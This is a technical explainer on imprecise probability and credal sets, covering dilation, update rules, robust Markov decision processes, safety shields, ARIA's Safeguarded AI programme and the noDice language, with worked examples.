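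Dividing one bound by another gives a looser result. The probability of two boys is at most ½, and the probability of the evidence is at least ½, so the quotient is 1. This is twice the true maximum, because the two bounds come from different distributions in the set.

Upper expectations avoid this mistake. A number c is an upper bound on the probability of A given B if p(A and B) ≤ c·p(B) for every member p. Equivalently, the following payoff has an upper expectation of at most 0:

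```
1 − c   if A and B both occur
−c      if B occurs without A
0       if B does not occur
```

The greatest conditional probability is the smallest c for which no expected payoff is positive. For the two children, the expected payoff is ½ − c if the alien child is a boy and −c/2 if the alien child is a girl. Neither is positive once c reaches ½, so the greatest conditional probability is ½. The backward calculation for sequences of steps can therefore handle evidence too, although finding the right c requires a search.

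### Dilation

Evidence can also make a credal set less informative, whatever the evidence turns out to be. Take the fair coin z (1 for heads) and the independent unknown bit x from the earlier matching program, and suppose somebody tells us whether they match. A match has probability ½ whatever the probability q that x is 1, so

```
P(heads | match)   =  (q/2) / (1/2)      =  q
P(heads | differ)  =  ((1−q)/2) / (1/2)  =  1 − q
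```

Before the answer, heads has probability exactly ½. After either answer, its probability can be anything from 0 to 1, because q can take any value in that range. In *Dilation for Sets of Probabilities*, Seidenfeld and Wasserman (1993) use the term dilation for cases like this, where the bounds on an event's probability widen under every possible result of an observation.

It also occurs in a version of the Monty Hall problem. A contestant picks door 1 of three, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to reveal a goat. If the car is behind door 1, the host can open either of the others, and nothing is known about how he chooses. Liell-Cock and Staton compute that, before the contestant sees which door the host opens, switching wins with probability exactly 2/3. Let b be the probability that the host opens door 2 when he has a choice. Given that he opens door 2, switching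 wins with probability 1/(1 + b), and given door 3, with probability 1/(2 − b). Both range from ½ to 1, depending on b. Switching is therefore still at least as good as staying, but the contestant no longer knows the exact probability that it wins.

Dilation of this kind requires the evidence to raise the probability of the event under some distributions in the set and lower it under others. In the coin example, a match favours heads if q is above ½ and tails if q is below ½. If we knew that q was between 0.6 and 0.9, a match would give heads a probability between 0.6 and 0.9, and a mismatch would give it a probability between 0.1 and 0.4. Neither interval contains ½, so we could infer from either answer whether heads or tails was more likely.

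### A planner who reverses the plan

Suppose that after hearing the answer, a planner may either bet on heads, which pays $100 if the coin shows heads, or take $40 for certain. The planner ranks options by their lower expectation. Before the answer, there are four plans:

| After "match" | After "differ" | Expected payoff | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| bet | bet | 50q + 50(1 − q) = 50 | $50 |
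| bet | take $40 | 50q + 20 | $20 |
| take $40 | bet | 20 + 50(1 − q) | $20 |
| take $40 | take $40 | 40 | $40 |

The best plan is to bet regardless of the answer. But once the answer arrives, the bet has a lower expectation of $0, so the planner takes the $40. This happens after either answer, so the planner can predict the reversal and would pay up to $10 not to hear the answer. Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994), in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, note that this conflicts with a Bayesian result, due to Ramsey and Good, that free information is worth having before a final decision.

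Each member of the set is consistent on its own, since its two conditional probabilities, q and 1 − q, average to ½. The reversal arises because the worst case is q = 0 after "match" and q = 1 after "differ". The updated planner guards against both, although they cannot both be true.

### Accepting it, or changing the model

One can accept dilation as an accurate description of what the agent knows. Anyone who hears "match" knows that the coin shows the same value as x, but knows nothing about x. To avoid the reversal, the planner then has to commit to a whole plan at the start and leave a machine to carry it out. This suits a controller whose code is fixed before it runs, but not an agent that has to replan along the way.

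Alternatively, we can restrict which sets are allowed. The modeller first gives a set of distributions for the observation, then a separate set for what follows each result, and allows every combination. Economists call such sets rectangular. In the example, the answer is "match" with probability ½. The probability of heads is u after "match" and v after "differ", where u and v can each take any value from 0 to 1 independently. The initial probability of heads, ½u + ½v, can therefore also be anything from 0 to 1. With this set, betting has a lower expectation of $0 from the start, so the planner plans to take the $40 and does so.

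The convex-set monad C builds its sets in this way, as do decision processes whose uncertainty is independent from step to step, but the model then loses the information that the coin is fair. Named choices keep the coin fair by using one q in both branches, but they allow the reversal. With ordinary conditioning and worst-case choice, a modeller cannot have both the tighter set and a consistent planner.

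### Other update rules

*When Do Credal Sets Stabilize?* (2025), which studies whether updating settles down to a fixed set, names two classical alternatives to the generalised Bayes rule. Dempster's rule divides greatest probabilities by greatest probabilities:

```
greatest P(A | B)  =  greatest P(A and B) / greatest P(B)
```

The geometric rule divides the smallest probability of A and the evidence together by the smallest probability of the evidence. For both this rule and Dempster's, applying the rule to "not A" gives the other bound. In the two-children example, "exactly one boy" has probability ½ in every distribution in the set, and the evidence, "at least one boy", has probability between ½ and 1. Dempster's rule therefore gives both "two boys" and "exactly one boy" a greatest probability of ½/1 = ½, so each has probability exactly ½. The geometric rule gives "exactly one boy" a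 smallest probability of ½/½ = 1.

| Rule | Two boys, given at least one | Heads, given a match |
|---|---|---|
| generalised Bayes | [0, ½] | [0, 1] |
| Dempster | ½ | [0, 1] |
| geometric | 0 | [0, 1] |

The three rules give completely different results for the children, but all three widen the range of probabilities for the coin (dilation). Dempster's rule favours distributions that gave the evidence a high probability, but every distribution in the set gave "match" the same probability, so the rule favours none of them.

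### Keeping the value of the other branch

Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, changes what each member of the set becomes after an update. The introductory series *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* describes it as a framework for studying artificial learning and intelligence. It is meant for agents whose world is too complex for any of their hypotheses to describe exactly, so a hypothesis may be a set of distributions instead of a single distribution.

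Each member becomes a pair (m, b), called an affine measure or a-measure. Here m gives every outcome a non-negative weight, and the weights need not add up to 1. The number b is a constant. The value of a payoff f is

```
Σ_x m(x)·f(x)  +  b
```

An ordinary distribution p starts as (p, 0). Let g be the payoff that the agent's plan earns at outcomes outside the evidence B. Learning B changes the pair as follows:

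```
m  becomes  m restricted to B
b  becomes  b + Σ_{x outside B} m(x)·g(x)
```

The unscaled weights record how much probability each member gave the evidence, which the generalised Bayes rule discards. Used alone, these weights would make a worst-case agent attend mainly to the members that gave the evidence low probability. For example, if one member gave the evidence probability ½ and another gave it 1/100, a payoff of 1 would be worth ½ under the first and 1/100 under the second. The constant corrects this by including the second member's expected payoff in the other 99% of cases.

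The planner who intends to bet after either answer now hears "match". Under the member with parameter q, the weights are q/2 for heads and (1 − q)/2 for tails. The constant is 50(1 − q), the value of the bet in the branch where x and z differ, which did not occur.

| Choice after "match" | Value | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|
| bet | 50q + 50(1 − q) = 50 | $50 |
| take $40 | 20 + 50(1 − q) | $20 |

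The planner bets, as planned. These are the first and third rows of the earlier table. In general, the planner acts as planned because, for each original member, the weights on B and the constant together give the expected value of the complete plan, so the worst case over members is the same before and after the evidence.

Finally, the agent rescales by subtracting one number from all the constants and dividing everything by another, so that a payoff of 0 has value 0 and a payoff of 1 has value 1. This doesn't change the ranking of choices. If the set has only one member, the constant is the same for every choice and drops out, which leaves Bayes' rule. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published an equivalent update in 1993, stated in terms of preferences rather than measures.

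The drawback is that evidence alone no longer determines the updated belief. If the plan after "differ" had been to take the $40, the constant would be $20 for every q, and the best choice after "match" would be to take the $40 as well. Two agents who start with the same credal set and see the same evidence can therefore reach different beliefs if their aims differ. The two classical rules are special cases. For payoffs between 0 and 1, setting g to 0 outside the evidence gives the smallest probabilities of the geometric rule, and setting it to 1 gives those of Dempster's rule. The infra-Bayesian update keeps decisions consistent, but it does not give a better answer about how likely heads is now, since both rules dilate the probability of heads.

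### Experiments with learning agents

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) present what they describe as the first proof-of-concept agent of this kind. It stores only the corners of its set of a-measures, which is enough because the unscaled update is linear and creates no new corners. As a check, they gave the agent a single a-measure in four bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly picks one of two arms with unknown chances of a reward. It behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent.

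In a second experiment, the chance of a reward is between 0.3 and 0.7 for arm 1 and between 0.4 and 0.8 for arm 2, and an unknown mechanism may reset both chances at every step. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls arm 2, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. It never switches, even if arm 1 keeps giving more reward, because the mechanism could lower arm 1's chance after the switch. The Bayesian agents do worse in their worst case, but Aryal and colleagues gave them priors concentrated on single corners of the allowed region. The researchers acknowledge that an agent with a uniform prior would also have chosen arm 2.

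Learning matters more in the "trap bandit". One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent does not know which is which. In a risky world, but not in a safe one, the better arm also carries a small chance of a reward of −1000. The infra-Bayesian agent has an ordinary prior over which arm is better but treats whether the world is safe or risky as an unknown choice, while the Bayesian agents assign a probability to it. Regret is the expected reward lost compared with a policy that knows the true world.

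| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

When most worlds are risky, the infra-Bayesian agent does as well as a Bayesian with the right prior and far better than one whose prior is badly wrong. Thompson sampling, a standard way of exploring at random, hardly helps the misinformed Bayesian, whose catastrophe rate stays at 64.5%. When most worlds are safe, caution leads to high regret. Each pull of the worse arm there adds 0.4 to regret, so a regret of 39.6 corresponds to 99 such pulls.

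These results support worst-case choice more than the new update rule, because all the rival agents are Bayesian. Comparison with a worst-case agent that conditions each member in the ordinary way would have shown how much the added constant contributes. Aryal and colleagues also tested Newcomb's problem, where a predictor fills a box according to the choice it expects the agent to make, and their agent found the best policy at every level of predictor accuracy. That test involves no updating, because the agent knows the whole set-up from the start. The implementation covers only problems without changing states, with finitely many outcomes and few hypotheses.

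### When to rescale

Discarding a likelihood too early causes problems even with a single distribution. An observation in a program removes the runs that disagree with the evidence, and the program has to rescale the remaining probabilities at some point. *Normalized Probabilistic Semantics is Not Associative* shows that if every composition rescales, the result depends on how the compositions are grouped.

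Suppose a fair coin selects one of two components. The first returns x, and its observation holds in 1/3 of runs. The second returns y, and its observation holds in 2/3 of runs.

```
rescale inside each component first:   x: 1/2              y: 1/2
combine first, rescale at the end:     x: 1/6, then 1/3    y: 1/3, then 2/3
```

Rescaling probabilities within a component discards information about how likely its observation was to hold. The generalised Bayes rule discards the same information when it rescales each distribution in a credal set separately.

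The ordinary Monty Hall problem, with a host who chooses at random, has the same structure. The contestant has picked the middle door, and the host opens the left one. If we rescale only at the end, the prize is behind the right door with probability 2/3. If we treat the host's choice and our observation of it as one component and rescale that first, the probability is ½. When the prize is in the middle, the host opens the left door only half the time, but rescaling first turns this ½ into 1. The second result is correct for a different game, in which someone forces the host to open the left door and the game stops if the prize is there.

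The numerical difference can be small enough to miss. Suppose 1/3 of patients have an illness, and a test is positive for 75% of the ill and 50% of the healthy. A patient's result is blurred, and reads as positive with probability 75%. Rescaling once at the end gives a 5/13 chance (about 38.5%) that the patient is ill. Computing this chance separately for a positive and a negative result, then averaging with weights 75% and 25%, gives 13/35 (about 37.1%). Statisticians call these Pearl's and Jeffrey's updates, respectively. *Normalized Probabilistic Semantics is Not Associative* treats the dependence on brackets as useful because it lets one language express both.

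When a model is assembled from parts, the safe default is for each part to pass on its unscaled weights. A program that runs from the first line to the last can rescale its running total as often as it likes and get the same answer as rescaling once at the end. But the answer can change if a later component rescales its own weights before it joins the rest. With three steps, the grouping is guaranteed not to matter if the first or second step involves no chance, or if the third contains no observation that can fail.

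When a model also has unknown choices, the rescaling must happen separately for each setting of those choices. Liell-Cock and Staton's implementation gives weight zero to the runs an observation rules out, and rescales only once the whole program is complete. In the two-child problem, the setting with an alien girl therefore keeps its weight of ½ until the end, so a later observation in another component can still combine with it correctly.

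## Worst-case bounds over many steps

A controller may make thousands of decisions in a row, and its designers want to guarantee a minimum score or a limit on the chance of an accident. The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each step the system is in one of finitely many states, an agent picks an action, and the next state is drawn from a known probability distribution that depends only on the current state and the action. A robust MDP replaces each known distribution with a set of distributions. In the simplest kind, an interval MDP, every transition probability has a lower and an upper limit, such as 0.6 and 0.9.

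*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) describes the model as a game. The agent chooses actions to raise the expected score, and an imaginary opponent called nature chooses transition probabilities to lower it. The worst case therefore depends on the rules for nature's choices, above all on whether a choice in one state restricts the choices in others.

### Rectangularity

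In an example of Suilen and colleagues, the agent can choose between actions a and b in state 0 but has only one action in state 2. There are three unknown probabilities: x for action a in state 0, y for action b in state 0, and z for state 2. They compare three sets of constraints:

| Constraints | Type of set |
|---|---|
| x, y and z each lie between 0.1 and 0.9 | (s,a)-rectangular |
| x lies between 0.1 and 0.4, y = 2x, z lies between 0.1 and 0.9 | s-rectangular |
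| x lies between 0.1 and 0.4, y = 2x, z = x | not rectangular |

An (s,a)-rectangular set lets nature choose transition probabilities separately for every state and action. An s-rectangular set lets nature choose separately for every state, but may link the choices for different actions within a state. The name comes from geometry. If x and y vary separately, the allowed pairs fill a rectangle, but if y must equal 2x, they form only a line. Interval MDPs are (s,a)-rectangular.

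When an uncertainty set links the probabilities for different actions in the same state, the worst case can depend on whether nature sees the agent's action before choosing those probabilities. In an example from *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026), action 1 leads to a good state with probability p and otherwise to a bad one, and action 2 has these probabilities swapped. Suppose p can be anything from 0 to 1. If nature chooses p after seeing the action, the agent cannot guarantee any chance of reaching the good state. If nature chooses first, the agent can toss a fair coin to pick an action and reach the good state with probability ½, whatever p is. Suilen and colleagues note that papers on s-rectangular sets often assume, without stating it, that nature chooses first.

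### The backward recursion

Let V_k(s) be the highest expected score that the agent can guarantee from state s with k steps left, and let U(s,a) be the set of distributions for action a in state s. With no steps left, V_0(s) is the score of s. For an (s,a)-rectangular set,

```
V_{k+1}(s)  =  max over a of  [ min over p in U(s,a) of  Σ_{s′} p(s′)·V_k(s′) ]
```

This is the nesting of lower expectations, with a maximum over actions added. As before, nature minimizes the expected score from every next state in the worst case, and rectangularity lets it do so for all of them at once. Nature then only has to choose p, and the agent takes the action with the largest resulting minimum.

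When probabilities are given as intervals, the inner minimum can be computed by sorting the next states by value. The worst distribution gives each state its lowest allowed probability, then assigns the remaining probability to the lowest-value states first, up to their upper limits. Suppose the next states have values 2, 5 and 9, with probabilities in [0.1, 0.5], [0.2, 0.6] and [0.1, 0.7]. The lower limits use up 0.4. Of the remaining 0.6, 0.4 goes to the first state, which reaches its upper limit, and 0.2 goes to the second. The worst distribution is therefore (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), with expected value 3.9.

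The recursion is exact if the set is rectangular and nature may choose afresh at every step. If the true probabilities are unknown but never change, the recursion still gives a valid guarantee, though possibly a lower one than necessary. The two cases give the same value in the common model where the run never ends and rewards are discounted by a constant factor, because the future looks the same on every visit to a state and nature can repeat the same worst choice. In a run of fixed length, the worst choice may depend on how many steps remain.

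Grand-Clément shows that, in one sense, rectangularity is the minimal assumption for recursions of this kind. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) examines models that link the probabilities in different states through common factors, including one that links only some of the states.

### A robot crossing a road

In Liell-Cock and Staton's own version of the two-move robot, each attempt to advance succeeds with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9. For a related robot, they treat the points as the near side, the middle and the far side of a road, and score them 0, −10 and 10. The table applies these scores to the simpler robot, with p and q for the chances of success on the first and second attempts:

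| p | q | Point 0 | Point 1 | Point 2 | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.48 | 0.36 | −1.2 |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.04 | 0.42 | 0.54 | 1.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.04 | 0.42 | 0.54 | 1.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.81 | 6.3 |

The chance of arrival at point 2 lies in [0.36, 0.81]. The expected score is

```
10·pq − 10·[p(1−q) + (1−p)q]  =  30pq − 10p − 10q
```

If we hold either chance fixed, the expected score is a straight-line function of the other, so its minimum and maximum are both among the four rows of the table. With one unknown per move, the expected score therefore lies in [−1.2, 6.3].

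Now let the second chance depend on where the robot is. We calculate backwards, starting with the second attempt:

```
from point 0:   −10q         lowest −9 (q = 0.9),   highest −6 (q = 0.6)
from point 1:   20q − 10     lowest  2 (q = 0.6),   highest  8 (q = 0.9)

lowest score:    (1−p)·(−9) + p·2  =  11p − 9,   which is −2.4 at p = 0.6
highest score:   (1−p)·(−6) + p·8  =  14p − 6,   which is  6.6 at p = 0.9
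```

A robot still at the near side does worst if its second attempt succeeds, because it then stops in the middle of the road, while a robot already in the middle does worst if the attempt fails. The worst case therefore needs q = 0.9 at point 0 and q = 0.6 at point 1, which is impossible if q must be the same at both points. Letting q differ widens the range to [−2.4, 6.6] but doesn't change the bounds on arrival, because a robot can arrive only if it makes its second attempt from point 1.

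An agent can guarantee a higher score if it can choose its actions. Suppose the robot may wait instead of moving. With one step left, it waits at point 0, scoring 0, and moves from point 1, scoring at least 2. Moving on the first step then guarantees a score of 0.6 · 2 = 1.2 instead of −2.4.

Škulj distinguishes three readings of an imprecise Markov chain, which is a robust MDP where the agent has no choices. The transition probabilities may be unknown but fixed for the whole run, they may change at each step, or they may depend on the entire history. Each reading allows strictly more processes than the one before. If the robot's chance of success is fixed at p for point 0 and r for point 1, its expected score is 10p² − 20p + 20pr, which again lies in [−1.2, 6.3]. If these chances may change between moves, the range widens to [−2.4, 6.6]. Letting them depend on the full history doesn't widen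 it further, because the score depends only on the final point.

### Which simplifications are safe

These ranges illustrate how simplifying a model affects its safety bounds. Treating one shared unknown as several separate ones keeps every original possibility, because the separate unknowns can still agree, and may add others. A safety bound therefore stays valid but may become loose. The inclusion theorem for named choices is an instance of this. Treating separate unknowns as shared removes possibilities and can make the bound false. For example, a model with one unknown per move meets the requirement that the robot's expected score be at least −2. If the chance of success in fact depends on the robot's position, the expected score can be −2.4, which violates the requirement.

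The same rule applies when different teams verify different components. Suppose two machines depend on one valve, and nobody knows whether it is open. The first machine draws 10 kW if the valve is open and 2 kW if it is shut, and the second does the reverse. Each team reports a maximum of 10 kW, which adds up to 20 kW, although the machines always draw 12 kW together. A cable sized for 20 kW is safe but thicker than necessary. But if each machine has its own valve and the combined model uses one name for both valves, the calculation gives 12 kW when the true maximum is 20 kW.

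The rule covers unknown choices but not random events. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) gives the example of two redundant components that each fail at a rate of at most 1/n. If the failures are independent, the components fail together at a rate of at most 1/n². For two obstacle detectors with n = 100, that limit is 1/10,000. It still holds if the detectors share an unknown failure rate but fail independently, because the square of any rate up to 1/100 is at most 1/10,000. But if all the failures come from thick fog that blinds both detectors 1% of the time, they fail together 1% of the time, a hundred times the calculated limit. Replacing one shared random event with two independent ones changes the distribution instead of enlarging the set. Without evidence of independence, the safe limit is 1/100, since the detectors cannot fail together more often than either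 one fails.

### The cost of keeping unknowns shared

Shared unknowns give tighter bounds but make them harder to compute. Take the robot with a fixed chance p at point 0, and let the chance at point 1 be 0.6. The probability that it ends in the middle of the road is

```
(1−p)·p + 0.4p  =  1.4p − p²
```

This equals 0.48 at p = 0.6 and 0.45 at p = 0.9, but reaches 0.49 at p = 0.7, so checking only the ends of the interval misses the worst case. With many shared parameters, the probability of reaching a state can be a complicated function of all of them.

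*On the Complexity of Reachability in Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (2019) analyzes how hard it is to decide whether some choice of parameters makes the probability of reaching a target at least, or at most, a given threshold. For Markov chains with a fixed number of parameters, this takes polynomial time. When the number of parameters is not fixed, the problem is complete for the existential theory of the reals, meaning it is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. According to *The Complexity of Reachability in Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (2020), such problems are NP-hard, so probably no efficient algorithm can solve them, but a polynomial amount of memory is enough.

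*The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024) credits Junges, Katoen, Pérez and Winkler with showing that the problem is just as hard for chains that never revisit a state, even with the threshold fixed at ½. For named choices, Liell-Cock and Staton point out that computing tight bounds is in general at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. Their exact method tries all 2ᵏ settings of k names.

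The rectangular recursion avoids this problem because its computation grows only linearly with the number of steps. An engineer with a large model can run it first and account for the shared unknowns only if the bound is too loose to meet the requirement.

### Shields for agents that misread their surroundings

A shield is a program that checks each action an agent proposes and blocks those that might be unsafe. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) presents a shield for agents that rely on an unreliable classifier, such as an aircraft that uses a camera to follow a runway's centre line. Scarbro and Mangal assume that the system's dynamics are known exactly. They use labelled examples to estimate how often each true state produces each reading, with a confidence interval for each probability. The shield keeps a set of belief states and allows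 an action only if its probability of being safe is at least β under every belief in the set.

The shield lets the classifier's error rates take different values within their intervals at each step, even though the classifier may well have one fixed set of rates. By the soundness rule, this keeps the guarantee valid. It also lets the shield update its current set of beliefs instead of recalculating everything from the full history.

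In a small example of theirs, the system is in state 1 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6, and otherwise in state 2. A reading arrives that has a probability between 0.7 and 0.9 in state 1 and between 0.2 and 0.4 in state 2. By Bayes' rule, the new probability of state 1 is at least

```
0.4·0.7 / (0.4·0.7 + 0.6·0.4)  =  7/13,  about 0.54
```

and at most 27/31, about 0.87. If an action is safe only in state 1, the shield allows it at β = 0.5 and blocks it at β = 0.6.

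With more states, the exact set of updated beliefs soon becomes unmanageable. Conditioning preserves the convexity of a set of joint distributions, but the joint distributions here are products of a belief and separately chosen reading probabilities, and such products need not form a convex set. The number of extreme cases also grows exponentially with the number of steps. Scarbro and Mangal therefore store only a lower and an upper limit for the probability of each state. These limits enclose the exact set, so using them may block some safe actions but cannot allow an action that the exact calculation would block.

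Suppose an action that counts as safe keeps the system in the safe region with probability at least γ. The system then stays safe for H steps with probability at least (βγ)^H, provided that the intervals contain the true error rates, which the method for building them ensures with a chosen confidence λ. This bound falls quickly as H grows. In the experiments, γ was 1 and the strictest β was 0.95, so the guaranteed probability of staying safe throughout the 20-step taxiing task was at most 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

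The experiments compared this shield with one that uses single estimates of the error rates and keeps a single belief. A run fails if the system leaves the safe region, and gets stuck if the shield blocks every action. For the "random" rows, Scarbro and Mangal drew error rates at random from the intervals for each run. For the "adversarial" rows, they searched the intervals for fixed rates that caused as many failures as possible. Each shield used the threshold that gave it the fewest failures.

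| Task | Error rates | Shield | Fail | Stuck | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| taxiing | random | set of beliefs | 25.5% | 21.5% | 53% |
| taxiing | random | single belief | 35.5% | 15.5% | 49% |
| taxiing | adversarial | set of beliefs | 27% | 34.5% | 38.5% |
| taxiing | adversarial | single belief | 37.5% | 14% | 48.5% |
| obstacles | random | set of beliefs | 6% | 80% | 14% |
| obstacles | random | single belief | 16% | 52% | 32% |
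| obstacles | adversarial | set of beliefs | 8% | 78% | 14% |
| obstacles | adversarial | single belief | 12% | 56% | 32% |

Keeping a set of beliefs reduced failures in every row, but usually also reduced the number of safely completed runs. With 200 runs per condition, the gap between 8% and 12% could be due to chance. The method was practical for the taxiing and obstacle tasks, with 16 and 50 states, but not for two others with 82 and 344 states. A version that needs less computation, because it tracks only 500 sampled beliefs, ran on all four tasks, but it doesn't have the same guarantee because it can miss the worst belief. In the 82-state task, balancing a pole on a cart, the true state can almost be determined from the readings. Every shield that could run on this task completed about 97–99% of runs safely at its best setting, so the extra caution was unnecessary.

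### World models for AI safety

Safeguarded AI is a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Under the original plan, set out in Dalrymple's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), operators would deploy an AI system only with a checked proof that it meets a safety requirement in a mathematical model of its surroundings. The plan called for known probabilities and Knightian uncertainty "within one monad", and a footnote named the convex-set monad as one candidate. The call for theory proposals, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), described credal sets as "an elegant baseline combination" of the two and defined correctness as a limit on the probability of harm that holds for every model in a class.

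The call was also for models that can run side by side and connect at interfaces. The convex-set monad is poorly suited to this because the order of independent steps affects its results. Named choices solve this problem for finite models. Liell-Cock and Staton list the foundations of safe AI among the applications of imprecise probability.

Dalrymple and colleagues describe a wider family of approaches, which they call guaranteed safe AI. Each combines a world model, a safety specification and a verifier that supplies a quantitative guarantee. The world model can be a set of models. It should cover every future effect relevant to safety and, where feasible, over-approximate these effects, since including too many is safer than missing some.

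A participant in a forum discussion of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* objects that this caution helps little, because most of the difficulty is in finding a model that predicts the world well at all. If the model cannot distinguish safe code from code that exploits an unknown vulnerability, a cautious verifier will block all code. This is a real limit of worst-case bounds. If we knew nothing about the robot's chance of success, we could only bound its probability of arrival between 0 and 1, which is sound but useless.

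The programme has since changed course. ARIA has cancelled its machine-learning area and moved that area's £18 million to tools for modelling and proof, because frontier AI advanced faster than expected. Ammann's revised plan from May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, still aims for a framework for both kinds of uncertainty and treats imprecise probabilistic models as a frontier for formal verification. But Ammann now considers timely international agreement on the original deployment scheme less likely. Applications now start with cybersecurity, and the programme ends in late 2027. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page announces £22 million for eight projects that test whether AI can help prove production software and hardware correct. Many such proofs involve no probabilities, so they can go ahead before the theory of imprecise world models is ready.

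## Programming languages and logics that compute the bounds

Three recent designs produce bounds for whole programs, and they differ in what an unknown choice may depend on. In noDice, a language by Gürtler and Kaminski, it may depend on everything before it. In IMP, a language by Liell-Cock and Staton, each unknown choice has a name, and no random event can influence its value. *Oblivious Probabilistic Outcome Logic* (Chen, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2026) presents OPOL, a logic with proof rules for programs in which an adversary fixes every unknown choice before the run starts.

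The table gives the probability that an unknown bit matches a fair coin under each design.

| Program | noDice | OPOL | IMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| choose the bit, then toss | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| toss, then choose the bit | 0 to 1 | ½ | ½ |
| toss, make an extra choice only if the coin shows 0, then choose the bit | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | ½ |

In the last row, the extra choice and the bit have different names in IMP.

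### noDice: choices that can react to chance

A noDice program can toss coins with known probabilities, make nondeterministic choices and observe events. Its meaning is a convex set of subdistributions, built with the sequencing rule of the convex-set monad C. noDice discards runs in which an observation fails and rescales each subdistribution in the set once, at the end. It then reports the greatest probability of a given result.

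Observations cause trouble because the best choice for a component may be the wrong one for the whole program. In an example of Gürtler and Kaminski, a fair coin first selects a branch. On heads, the program returns "true" with probability 0.75. On tails, an unknown choice selects one of two components:

| Component | Chance that its observation holds | Chance of "true" | Chance of "true" in the whole program |
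|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5/0.75, about 0.667 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.37625/0.525, about 0.717 |

Component A is better on its own, but B's observation usually fails, which removes most of the tails runs and leaves the more favourable heads runs. If heads gives "true" with probability 0.55 instead, A becomes the better choice again. Olmedo and colleagues proved in 2018 that expectation transformers defined command by command cannot handle both unknown choices and conditioning.

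noDice avoids the problem by guessing the answer c and applying the earlier payoff test for conditional probabilities (1 − c for "true", −c otherwise, 0 if an observation fails), which the ordinary backward calculation can handle. On tails, A is worth 0.5·(0.5 − c) and B is worth 0.05·(0.05 − c), so B is better for c = 0.7. The whole program is then worth 0.00875, which is positive, so the true maximum is above 0.7. For c = 0.72 the value is −0.00175, so the maximum is below 0.72. noDice keeps halving the range in this way until the error is at most about one in a million.

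To keep this calculation small, noDice first turns the program into a decision diagram, a graph in which each node stands for one coin toss or unknown choice and has an outgoing edge for each of its two results. The end points are the program's possible outputs, plus one for failed observations. noDice merges identical parts of the graph and leaves a coin out of any path where it makes no difference. In the runway program, for example, later steps depend only on the vehicle's current location, so each time step adds a layer to the diagram instead of multiplying its size. noDice then treats the diagram as a Markov decision process, with random outcomes at the coin nodes and free decisions at the choice nodes.

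### Why the order of the variables matters

With coins alone, the order of the nodes affects the size of a diagram but not the answer, because sums can be taken in any order. Unknown choices bring in maxima, which do not swap with sums. Cho, Gouwar and Holtzen (2025), in *Scaling Optimization over Uncertainty via Compilation*, illustrate this with a person who must decide whether to carry an umbrella before knowing the weather. The chance of rain is 10%, and the scores are

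| | Rain | No rain | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| umbrella | 10 | −5 | −3.5 |
| no umbrella | −100 | 0 | −10 |

The best expected score is −3.5. If the weather comes first in the diagram, a backward calculation uses the better option for each kind of weather and gives 0.1·10 + 0.9·0 = 1, which would be correct for somebody with a perfect forecast.

In noDice, a choice can depend on earlier coin flips but not later ones, so the diagram has to follow the order of the program. This rules out reordering the coin flips, a standard way of shrinking the diagram. Dice, the purely probabilistic language that noDice extends, can reorder them freely.

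Cho and colleagues study decisions that cannot depend on any chance outcome. Putting every decision at the top of the diagram gives the right answer, but can make the diagram enormous. They therefore allow any order, which gives an upper bound on the right answer. Their search fixes the decisions one at a time and computes an upper bound on what the remaining decisions could achieve. If that bound is no better than the value of a complete plan already found, the search skips every plan that starts with the same decisions.

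### Where noDice is fast

Gürtler and Kaminski compared noDice with Storm, a model checker that works directly on Markov decision processes. They gave each tool 20 minutes per problem. These are some of the results for programs with unknown choices:

| Problem | States, noDice | States, direct model | Time, noDice | Time, Storm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| runway with 45 locations and 45 readings | 2,200 | 1 million | 1.5 s | 8.7 s |
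| Hepar2, a medical diagnosis network | 2,000 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 0.3 s | 24 s |
| logic puzzle with 40 variables, half of them unknown | 23,000 | 1.2 × 10¹³ | 20 s | over 20 min |
| Alarm, another diagnosis network | 6,900 | 1.8 × 10¹⁶ | 162 s | 5.2 s |
| packets in a computer network | 40,000 | 60,000 | 67 s | 0.08 s |
| contract-signing protocol | 2,000 | 500,000 | 234 s | 0.3 s |

noDice spends nearly all its time building the diagram, so a small final model does not guarantee a fast answer. It does well when a problem has many variables, which Storm would have to combine into a huge number of states. In the packet problem, two variables describe the whole state, and building a diagram is wasted effort. Alarm doesn't fit this pattern, and Gürtler and Kaminski do not explain why.

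The share of unknown choices hardly affects noDice's running time. In the logic puzzle, the time stayed between 19.5 and 19.7 seconds as that share rose from none to all of the 40 variables. On purely probabilistic coupon-collecting problems, noDice took one and a half to two times as long as Dice.

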